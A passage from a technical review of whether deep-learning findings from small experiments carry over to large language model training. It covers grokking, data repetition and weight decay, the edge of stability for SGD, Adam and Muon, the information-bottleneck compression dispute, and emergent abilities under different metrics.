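Pretraining lacks the main conditions for this kind of grokking. The dataset is huge, the model does not pass over it thousands of times, and developers choose initial weights that avoid lazy training. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, and they treat it as an edge case.

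Two studies nevertheless report something similar to grokking, but both had to change its definition. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not.

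| Work | What the network does first | What it does later | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Answers the training equations correctly | Answers unseen equations correctly | A few thousand equations, up to about 110,000 passes |
| Liu and colleagues | Fits a small training set | Does well on held-out examples | Usually 1,000 examples or fewer, many passes |
| Li and colleagues | Reaches a low, stable loss on a group of training texts | Answers related benchmark questions correctly | Web-scale text, about one pass |
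| Muckatira and colleagues | Judges 80% of pairs correctly when the key phrase appeared in training | Judges 80% correctly when it did not | About 200 million tokens of web text |

Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once the model's loss on it is low and stable. They acknowledge that in a single pass, the loss on a text can become low before the model has trained on it. In that case the model has generalized to the text, so "memorization" here means something different from what it means in Power's experiment. They also found no general transition in which the model fits most of the data and later improves on most tests. They use "local grokking" to describe a delay between when the model fits a particular group of texts and when it improves on the benchmark questions most similar to them.

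Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly. This weakens their evidence, because accuracy within such a group is bound to jump at that checkpoint even if the model improves steadily overall. Muckatira and colleagues add that Li's team fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining alone may not account for the changes, and that the team had no validation split.

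Muckatira and colleagues approximated that split by checking whether the phrase that decides each grammatical contrast appeared word for word in the training text. In five of six eligible types of grammar, the model reached 80% accuracy later on phrases that had not appeared than on those that had. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. But phrases that appear in a sample of web text are probably also more common and therefore easier, which random splits do not rule out. The delay suggests that the model handles familiar phrases before it applies the rule more widely, but it does not show that the model first overfitted and then recovered.

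There is more support for a looser resemblance, which is that internal change can come before visible improvement both in grokking and in language model training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes language models in which attention patterns for syntax, or circuits for recalling facts, formed before the related test scores improved. The review notes that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

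Other effects also depend on fitting the training set. In epoch-wise double descent, test loss rises as a network overfits and then falls again. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) reports this second fall after about 7,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels randomly changed, but only in the largest of three networks. In neural collapse, the final-layer features of all examples in a class converge towards a single point as training continues beyond zero training error. Language-model pretraining does not approach that stage.

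### How much repetition language models tolerate

All of this could change if developers have to repeat their data many times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the effect. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarized the declining value of repetition with a formula for the effective amount of data:

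D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. With this value of R*, four passes are worth about 3.7 times the unique data, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times. No amount of repetition is worth more than about 16 times the unique data.

The formula cannot represent overfitting, because more repetition never raises its predicted loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data made the loss rise again. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even when each used its best number of passes.

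Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. The best value was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these values, the loss fell steadily as model size increased. This agrees with a theory of regression with more parameters than examples, under which the right amount of regularization is predicted to remove double descent. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, another standard remedy for small datasets, lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result, which used both methods.

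Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, show how the same weight decay can be wrong in one regime and right in the other. They add a penalty for overfitting to the usual scaling law for a model with N parameters:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

The last term is zero when the model sees each token once. It grows with the number of extra passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but this helps only when repetition makes the penalty large enough. The law therefore predicts a compute budget above which strong weight decay is better.

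A more detailed version of the law also predicts a different optimal model size and number of passes over the data than the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the optimum is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the detailed law, and 950 million parameters and seven passes under the older formula. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and compared their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.73, and the smaller one 19.34.

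### Old regularizers that work again

Small batches also have an advantage again when language models train repeatedly on the same data. Min trained models repeatedly on one billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes at each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, batches of 64 sequences gave a validation loss of 2.977, compared with 3.124 for batches of 512. Late in training, the large-batch run had the lower training loss but the higher validation loss, the same pattern Xiao saw on ImageNet. Two formulas based on single-pass training gave batch sizes about three to five times larger than the best one.

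Batches could still be too small, since batches of 16 sequences overfitted more than batches of 64. Gradient noise and weight decay partly replaced each other. Tuning weight decay mattered a great deal with large batches but much less near the best batch size. Small batches make training slow because they require many sequential steps. Min estimates that getting close to the best result for a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years.

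Random masking has a similar effect because it hides some of the input, so the model cannot rely on the details of a particular passage. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second loss on masked text to training that already used strong weight decay. The gain grew from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, as one would expect if larger models overfit more.

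These results show that a finding can fail to transfer and later become useful because practice has changed. It is less certain how soon this will affect frontier models. The models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters and repeated all their data, often more than ten times, whereas large runs usually repeat only selected parts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a larger model for four passes over its data, there was little overfitting to correct. Overfitting may become a problem after fewer passes in mixture-of-experts models, such as the K2 and DeepSeek models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that these models overfit more to repeated data.

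Repetition can also mislead proxy experiments when only part of the data is scarce. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) searched for the best mixture of a large web collection and WikiText, a small set of good Wikipedia articles. At the same mixture, a run with one-sixteenth as many tokens repeats WikiText one-sixteenth as often, so a high share of WikiText looks better than it would in the full run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the share chosen from the short runs was off by 85 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues also cut WikiText to one-sixteenth of its size, to match the full run's number of repetitions, the error fell to 10 points. This correction did not help a 30-million-parameter model. For the largest model, extrapolating from two run lengths without the correction also worked fairly well, but it used 19% of the full run's tokens instead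 of about 6%.

### Repetition after pretraining

Strong weight decay does not reliably help fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning often uses small datasets, as the older experiments did. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found only a small, noisy effect, and cites Kim and colleagues' finding that strong weight decay did not help when an already pretrained model continued training on limited data.

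Repeating examples can be useful during fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on worked solutions to reasoning problems, keeping the total number of training steps fixed. A seven-billion-parameter model that saw 400 examples 128 times scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than one that saw 51,200 examples once.

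The test scores stopped improving at about the point where the model could predict every token of its training examples. The validation loss kept rising, which would normally be a sign of harmful overfitting. The scores improved while the model was memorizing, whereas in grokking they improve long afterwards. Part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. After one pass over the large dataset, the model completed 24% of its answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes over a smaller one.

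Kopiczko and colleagues have no full explanation for the effect, and too much repetition can reduce the gain. A four-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 8.4% after one pass to 29.1% after eight, then fell to 12.4% after 128.

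## Do results from full-batch gradient descent hold for mini-batch and adaptive training?

Theorists often study full-batch gradient descent because it has no sampling noise, but developers train large models on mini-batches with AdamW or Muon. In the best-known finding from full-batch training, called the edge of stability, the curvature of the loss rises until it reaches a limit that depends on the learning rate, then stays near that limit. This finding partly transfers to language models, where curvature also adapts to the learning rate for much of pretraining, but the original formula for the limit does not hold. The finding also does not imply that the largest stable learning rate is the best one.

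### The stability limit on a parabola

Take the loss L(x) = λx²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0 and the same curvature λ everywhere. Its slope is λx, so a gradient step gives

x(new) = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

On a quadratic with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηλ at each step. If ηλ is below 1, x shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, x changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so x diverges. The limit is therefore λ = 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01. At a curvature of 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x grows more than tenfold in 25 steps.

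A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent moves independently along each of these directions, so training diverges if the largest curvature, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Classical theory therefore recommends keeping the sharpness below 2/η throughout training.

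### What happens in full-batch training

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that ordinary networks do not stay below the limit. They trained a small network on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, using all of them for every step. The sharpness rose steadily, an effect they called progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked.

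The sharpness then stayed at 200 or just above it for the rest of training. On a parabola, a sharpness above 200 would have made training diverge, but here the loss kept falling over longer periods, even though it went up and down from step to step. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300, which shows that the learning rate had been holding it down.

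The same pattern appeared in other image networks, a transformer trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text, and deep linear networks. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wider networks. It disappears in the lazy infinite-width limit because the Hessian hardly changes during training, so a theorist who worked only with that limit would not have discovered the edge of stability.

### Why training does not diverge

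A parabola cannot explain the recovery because its curvature is the same everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, added the next term of the expansion, which describes how the curvature changes as the weights move. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each step gives

x(new) ≈ −(1 + ηy)x

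y(new) ≈ y + η(a − bx²/2)

Here a measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and b is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient. The two equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηa per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive, so x flips sign and grows at every step.
3. When x² exceeds 2a/b, the bracket in the second equation becomes negative and the sharpness falls.
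4. Once y is negative, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

Along the steepest direction, the loss is shaped like the cross-section of a valley. Bouncing between the walls moves the weights towards places where the valley is wider. As a result, gradient descent roughly minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. This explains why the sharpness stops rising, but Damian and colleagues assume progressive sharpening rather than deriving it, and they treat only one unstable direction at a time.

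With several unstable directions, the exact motion is much harder to follow. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe its average over time instead. The displacement x averages to zero, but x² does not, so the oscillation leaves a lasting effect on the path of the weights w. With one unstable direction, the averaged path follows

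dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average of x². The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness. Requiring the sharpness to stay constant gives σ² = 2a/b, the same value at which the equations of Damian and colleagues balance. The loss along this averaged path, called a central flow, falls steadily even while the network's actual loss goes up and down.

Central flows accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several image and sequence networks, for both gradient descent and RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. But the derivation is informal and applies only to full-batch training. Nobody had derived a mini-batch version when Cohen and colleagues published it.

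### Mini-batches change which curvature matters

The 2021 experiments had already shown that the formula does not apply directly to SGD. The sharpness did not always settle, and smaller batches led to lower values. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that does settle at 2/η, which they named batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²]

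Here g is the gradient on a random batch B, and H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. Batch sharpness measures how strongly each batch's loss curves along the step that batch produces. In three kinds of image network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size tested. Ordinary sharpness stopped rising at about the same time, but at a lower level.

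A value near 2/η does not by itself show that curvature limits training. With noisy gradients and a fixed learning rate, the weights oscillate even where the loss is nearly flat. Andreyev and Beneventano showed that a similar ratio is about 2/η during any such oscillation. Their ratio uses the full dataset's Hessian in place of H_B and the full gradient's squared length as the denominator.

They therefore changed the settings partway through training. When they cut the batch size after batch sharpness had reached the limit of 2/η, the loss spiked and batch sharpness then returned to the limit. Ordinary sharpness had stayed below the limit, so it could not have caused the spike.

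This also exposes a problem with the common practice of modeling SGD as full-batch gradient descent plus random noise. Andreyev and Beneventano added noise with the same covariance as SGD's, but the ordinary sharpness still rose to 2/η. The noise reproduced the lower level only when it preserved how curvature varies from batch to batch. Their experiments covered only image classification and did not include momentum or Adam.

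### Adam has a higher limit and allows sharper solutions

Adam's division by √v is equivalent to changing the units of each weight, which also changes the curvature. The relevant matrix is the preconditioned Hessian,

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

where P is a diagonal matrix holding the values of √v. Adam's momentum raises the limit for this matrix's largest eigenvalue to

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

The setting β₁ is the fraction of the old gradient average that Adam keeps at each step. With the common value of 0.9, the limit is 38/η.

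*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this number in full-batch training of several image networks. The formula strictly applies only if P is fixed, but the preconditioned sharpness settled near the limit while P kept changing. The paper found similar effects in mini-batch training, especially with larger batches.

Ordinary sharpness, by contrast, usually kept rising under Adam. Adam's scaling adjusted as the weights entered sharper regions, so training could continue where gradient descent cannot remain. The constraint that Damian and colleagues derived therefore does not limit ordinary sharpness under Adam. Any argument that training avoids sharp solutions because of the 2/η limit fails for the optimizer that most language models use.

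### Measurements in language models

Direct tests in language models came late because computing the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, takes a lot of computation. *Taming Curvature* (2026) notes that researchers had verified the theory only in models of up to about 25 million parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tracks the true sharpness throughout the pretraining of a 14-million-parameter model but relies on an estimate for larger models.

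In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of about 100 million parameters with AdamW and batches of about a million tokens. The preconditioned sharpness stayed at Adam's limit while the learning rate was constant and rose when the learning rate fell. Weight decay of strength γ lowers the limit slightly, from 2/η to 2/η − γ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the limit falls from 2,000 to 1,999.9.

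For larger models they used critical sharpness, a measure of curvature that takes less compute. It equals 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the current update direction would raise the loss. Finding η_c takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. In the open model OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell early on, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the stage after it. The theory predicts this rise when the learning rate is falling.

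Kalra and colleagues' result shows progressive sharpening at seven billion parameters, but it does not show that the model was at the edge of stability. They measured sharpness with batches about 60 times smaller than those used in training, which changes the stability limit. They also reconstructed Adam's running averages because they did not have the originals.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs, using models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several multiples of the actual learning rate. If the simulated weights start to diverge at a multiple of about 1, the real run is at the edge of stability. The simulation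 includes the variation in curvature between batches, so it does not depend on a simple formula such as 2/η.

They first had to correct for directions in which the loss curved downwards, because this negative curvature would make the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate. After learning-rate warm-up, the strongest negative curvature was at most about a tenth of the strongest positive curvature, but that was enough to spoil the simulation. With the correction, many checkpoints were at the edge.

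The two main exceptions were large cuts in the learning rate and small batches. After a large enough cut, training left the edge and did not return during the run. In a small model trained on web text with batches of 256 sequences, or about 260,000 tokens, the simulation stayed stable after early training at every learning rate tested. With 512 or 1,024 sequences, the model was at the edge for much of the constant-learning-rate period. Across five datasets, reaching the edge tended to require larger batches on the datasets where larger batches could also be used without raising the final loss much.

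Frontier runs use large batches, so they may well be at the edge of stability while their learning rate is constant, and leave it when the learning rate decays. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model Cai and colleagues tested had 787 million parameters, and the K2 Team's flagship has 375 billion, almost 500 times as many.

When gradient descent runs on a parabola and the learning rate η times the curvature λ equals 2, three things happen together: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and training is on the border between stable and unstable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models of 22 million to one billion parameters using Muon without its usual momentum. A version of sharpness adapted to Muon still rose to about 2/η, and training reached the point where a step leaves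 the loss roughly unchanged on average. But successive updates were far from exact reversals, though larger batches made them more opposed. The curvature limit therefore held in these runs, but describing the weights as bouncing back and forth between two walls is less accurate.

### The edge does not identify the best learning rate

Curvature adapts to the learning rate, so a network can train at the edge of stability with many different learning rates. Training there doesn't show that the learning rate is good.

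The full-batch experiments showed that very small learning rates waste training steps. Cohen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that one standard image network would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay below the edge of stability throughout training. It would then take at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy, against 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16. This is strong evidence against staying below the edge for the whole run. But because the comparison measures only how fast the network fits its training data, it does not show that the largest learning rate that avoids divergence gives the best final model.

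Experiments on language models provide evidence against that stronger claim. The best learning rate in Xiao's experiments was far below the largest stable one. Cai and colleagues found that training can go well past the edge without diverging. However, the final loss was higher with a peak learning rate of 0.04 than with smaller rates. At that peak rate, the estimated stability limit was on average a tenth of the rate in use.

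Kalra and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the measured curvature to keep the learning rate at the edge of stability at every step. This could beat a constant learning rate, but not the usual schedule of warm-up and decay. The immediate change in loss is also an unreliable guide to the final loss. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate partway through training models with 22 million and 130 million parameters, the loss could rise at first and still end lower after the final decay.

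Curvature measurements may be more useful for choosing data. Kalra and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of web text and mathematics, and measured how large a step each mixture allowed before the loss on various tasks rose. A mixture with about 70% web text allowed the largest step. In training runs of one billion tokens, a mixture with about 60% web text gave the best balance between improving at mathematics and keeping general knowledge.

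## When does the measurement create the finding?

Most of the failures to transfer so far came from differences in training, but a finding can also depend on how researchers measure the network. A metric can make gradual progress look like a jump, and an estimator can show a quantity falling when it is constant. These problems have led to long disputes over whether networks compress information about their inputs as they train, and whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Better measurements removed much, but not all, of each effect.

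### Fitting, then compression

The information bottleneck theory says that a good layer keeps what it needs to predict the answer and discards the rest of the input. In symbols, the layer's activations T should minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where X is the input, Y is the answer and β sets how much prediction counts. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another.

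*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tested the theory on small networks that sorted 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and the hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output levels off near −1 and 1.

The layers gained information about the class for the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the next several thousand. Fifty networks with different starting weights followed very similar paths. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the two phases fitting and compression, and attributed compression to the noise in SGD. They argued that once the training error is small, this noise dominates the gradient, and the weights drift at random in a way that removes irrelevant detail.

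They believed compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. They also expected the transition to be sharper in larger networks, but said someone should verify this on larger problems.

### Why the measurement needs bins or noise

Mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), with H(T) = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible values of T, and p is the probability of each. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the input fixes the activations and H(T|X) is zero. With tanh, different inputs almost always give different activations, if only slightly. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information is therefore log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits before, during and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) concludes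 that the changes in the earlier plots must have been estimation errors.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins to get a value that could change. They counted two inputs as the same if they fell into the same bin for every neuron in the layer. Other researchers calculate the information as if the activations contained random noise. Both methods ignore small differences between activations that the network can use.

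### How saturation produces apparent compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explained the effect with a single hidden neuron, h = tanh(wx), whose input x follows a standard normal distribution. The top bin covers activations from 0.933 to 1, so every input with wx above about 1.68 falls into it. Calculating the binned information for three weights gives:

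| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two end bins | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | about 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | about 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% | about 2.0 bits |

As w grows further, the estimate approaches 1 bit, because nearly every input falls into one of the two end bins. Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls, even though the true mutual information is infinite throughout.

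Saturation, the movement of activations towards the flat ends of tanh, really happens in the network, but information appears to be lost only if the bins are too coarse to separate the saturated activations. Saxe and colleagues tested this by keeping the tanh network and using bins that became narrower towards −1 and 1. Compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers near the output lost information, at the very end of training, when the activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer could no longer distinguish them.

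They also tried ReLU, which has no upper limit and is much more common in practice. With 100 equal bins, the ReLU layers gained information throughout training. Deep linear networks did not compress either.

Other experiments contradicted the proposed cause and the link to generalization. Tanh networks compressed just as much when trained with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. When Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on only 30% of the data, the networks compressed and still overfitted. Some linear networks generalized well without compressing.

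### The reply, and evidence of clustering

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected during the peer review of Saxe's paper that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, *Information Bottleneck*). Their reply included a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression in their ReLU networks. Another group later developed its own estimator and found both phases in the ReLU example.

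In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 studies, of which six had found compression, five had not, and nine had mixed results. He argues that results from different estimators do not necessarily conflict, because the estimators measure different things under the same name. Much of the reported compression was geometric, meaning activations shrank or formed tight clusters.

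Goldfeld and colleagues provided direct evidence for clustering. They added a little noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement, which made the mutual information finite and let them estimate it accurately. Small amounts of noise barely affected a network's accuracy on handwritten digits. In the original tanh network, the information fell as the hidden representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together. When they constrained the weights so that the neurons rarely saturated, the clusters and nearly all the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it, so the network did not need compression to generalize.

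The information can also fall without saturation. In a linear version of the same narrowing network, it fell because inputs formed clusters and the later layers had fewer dimensions. Saxe's linear network had a hidden layer as wide as its input, which may explain why it did not compress.

### What remains when the measurement is exact

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by changing the network. They trained it with activations that could take only 256 values, so that any information lost to rounding was lost to the network too. They could then compute the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU, but the hidden layers differed:

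| Network | Measurement | Compression in hidden layers | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 30 equal bins | Yes | Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby |
| Tanh | Bins that narrow towards −1 and 1 | None in most layers | Saxe and colleagues |
| Tanh with 256 activation values | Exact | Only in the last hidden layer | Lorenzen and colleagues |
| ReLU | 100 equal bins | None | Saxe and colleagues |
| ReLU with 256 activation values | Exact | None | Lorenzen and colleagues |

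Coarse bins therefore exaggerated compression, which also occurs in a network with limited precision, but in fewer layers. Lorenzen and colleagues also found slight compression in a ReLU network that had to pass handwritten digits through a layer of two neurons. Wider networks were more accurate and kept nearly all the information. The general claim that deep networks generalize because they compress turned out not to hold.

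*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the theory to language models, measuring checkpoints of the open OLMo2 models on 10,000 samples of web text. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the input and then lost some of it, moving towards the theory's optimum. The model with one billion parameters went through the first phase but then moved slowly away from the optimum, so an experiment limited to small models would have missed the second phase. Across 47 open models, those closer to the optimum tended to do better on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

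This phenomenon is similar, but there is little reason to think it has the original mechanism. The estimator of Conklin and colleagues is a softer version of binning. It scales every activation vector to the same length and compares it with random directions, so it can detect clustering by direction but not growth in size. It is also unclear what a language model should compress towards. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that the theory defines the optimum for one target, whereas a general-purpose model must handle tasks that nobody specified in advance.

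### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The second dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an ability as emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. If such jumps are real, experiments on small models could not predict what a larger one will do.

But a steady improvement can look like a jump if the metric requires a long answer to be entirely correct. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

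accuracy = p^L

For L = 10:

| p | Accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, errors per answer fall from five to one, but accuracy reaches only 35%. A small test set makes the change look even sharper. A model with 0.1% accuracy would get every question wrong on a 1,000-question test about 37% of the time.

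Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported jumps result from how performance is measured. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that the team found no emergent abilities on most of the benchmark's metrics. The team counted a result as emergent if the full range of scores across model sizes was more than 100 times the median difference, a criterion the survey describes as debatable.

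Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in small vision networks, where nobody had reported any. One of their metrics counted a picture as correctly reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. This shows that a metric can create an apparent jump without any sudden change in the network, but not that every jump in language models has this cause.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

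Some jumps persist when researchers change the metric. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) examined three BIG-Bench tasks in which models write out an answer. Performance rose sharply under every metric the benchmark provided, including ones that give partial credit. However, a metric that gives partial credit can still be nonlinear in per-word accuracy. One of those metrics, BLEU, rewards matching runs of up to four words. If each word is independently right with probability p, a four-word run is right with probability p⁴.

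In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models' performance on multiple-choice exams by pretraining loss instead of size. Besides accuracy, they used two smoother metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. A model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores zero. All three measures improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

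This is good evidence that discontinuous scoring is not the whole explanation. Still, a continuous metric can miss early progress. A model may have learned the relevant fact before it can match that fact to an option's letter, and then even the probability of the right letter would stay near 25%. The 2025 survey also reports that discontinuities remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. Pretraining loss can therefore improve smoothly while performance on some downstream tasks is hard to predict.

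Simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures are more convincing than a jump in one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such jumps during training in measures including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganization of the model. These measures are probably related, though, so they are not independent confirmations.

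The shape of a curve can depend on the choice of horizontal axis too. Double descent, in which test error rises and then falls a second time, can also occur as a network gains parameters. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that this shape depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure for nonlinear networks.

### Checks for false and hidden effects

The simplest check is to change the metric or the estimator. This would have revealed part of the problem in the compression work, as it did for grokking, which looks less abrupt when measured by loss than by accuracy. But two estimators can share a flaw, so it also helps to change something that shouldn't affect the result and see whether the result changes.

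Saxe and colleagues rescaled the weights of a linear network that computes w₂w₁x. Halving w₁ and doubling w₂ leaves every output the same, so the two versions generalize equally well. But the hidden activations are halved, so an estimator that assumes a fixed amount of noise gives a lower value for their mutual information. That value therefore cannot by itself explain how well the network generalizes. Measures of similarity between two networks' representations also need to be checked for whether they change when the networks' outputs do not.

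Researchers can also take the measurement on a network where the effect should be absent. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that noise came to dominate the gradients of a network trained on MNIST, and suggested that this was enough for compression to occur there. Saxe and colleagues found the same change in ReLU and linear networks that did not compress, so the change, though real, was not evidence of compression.

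Testing a network where the effect is known to be present is just as important, because a poor measurement can hide a real effect. Goldfeld and colleagues trained an image network on MNIST and sorted each neuron's activations into only two bins. Even so, the layers had so many neurons that nearly all of the 10,000 test pictures got different patterns, and the information estimate stayed close to its maximum throughout training. When measured one at a time, most neurons in the third layer did lose information. Distances between the pictures' activations also showed that the later layers separated the digits into classes.

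A total can hide a change in one of its parts. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The layer's total information about the input showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs fell while the network was learning the task. A language model's average loss can also hide a sudden improvement on a few tokens. If 1% of tokens require arithmetic and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls by 1, the average falls by only 0.01.

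## When does a small-scale gain come from a weak baseline?

Researchers usually test a new training method on small models by comparing it with a standard one, the baseline. If they tune the new method more thoroughly, some or all of its gain may come from the tuning, even if they measure both results correctly. Optimizers provide the clearest record of this problem. Researchers claimed that many new optimizers trained twice as fast as AdamW, but careful retuning reduced the gains to 1.4 times or less. Muon was among the best after retuning, and developers now use it for some very large models, but researchers disagree about whether its advantage shrinks as models grow.

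### Why small tuning errors look like large speedups

A language model's loss falls slowly as computation C increases:

loss ∝ C^(−α)

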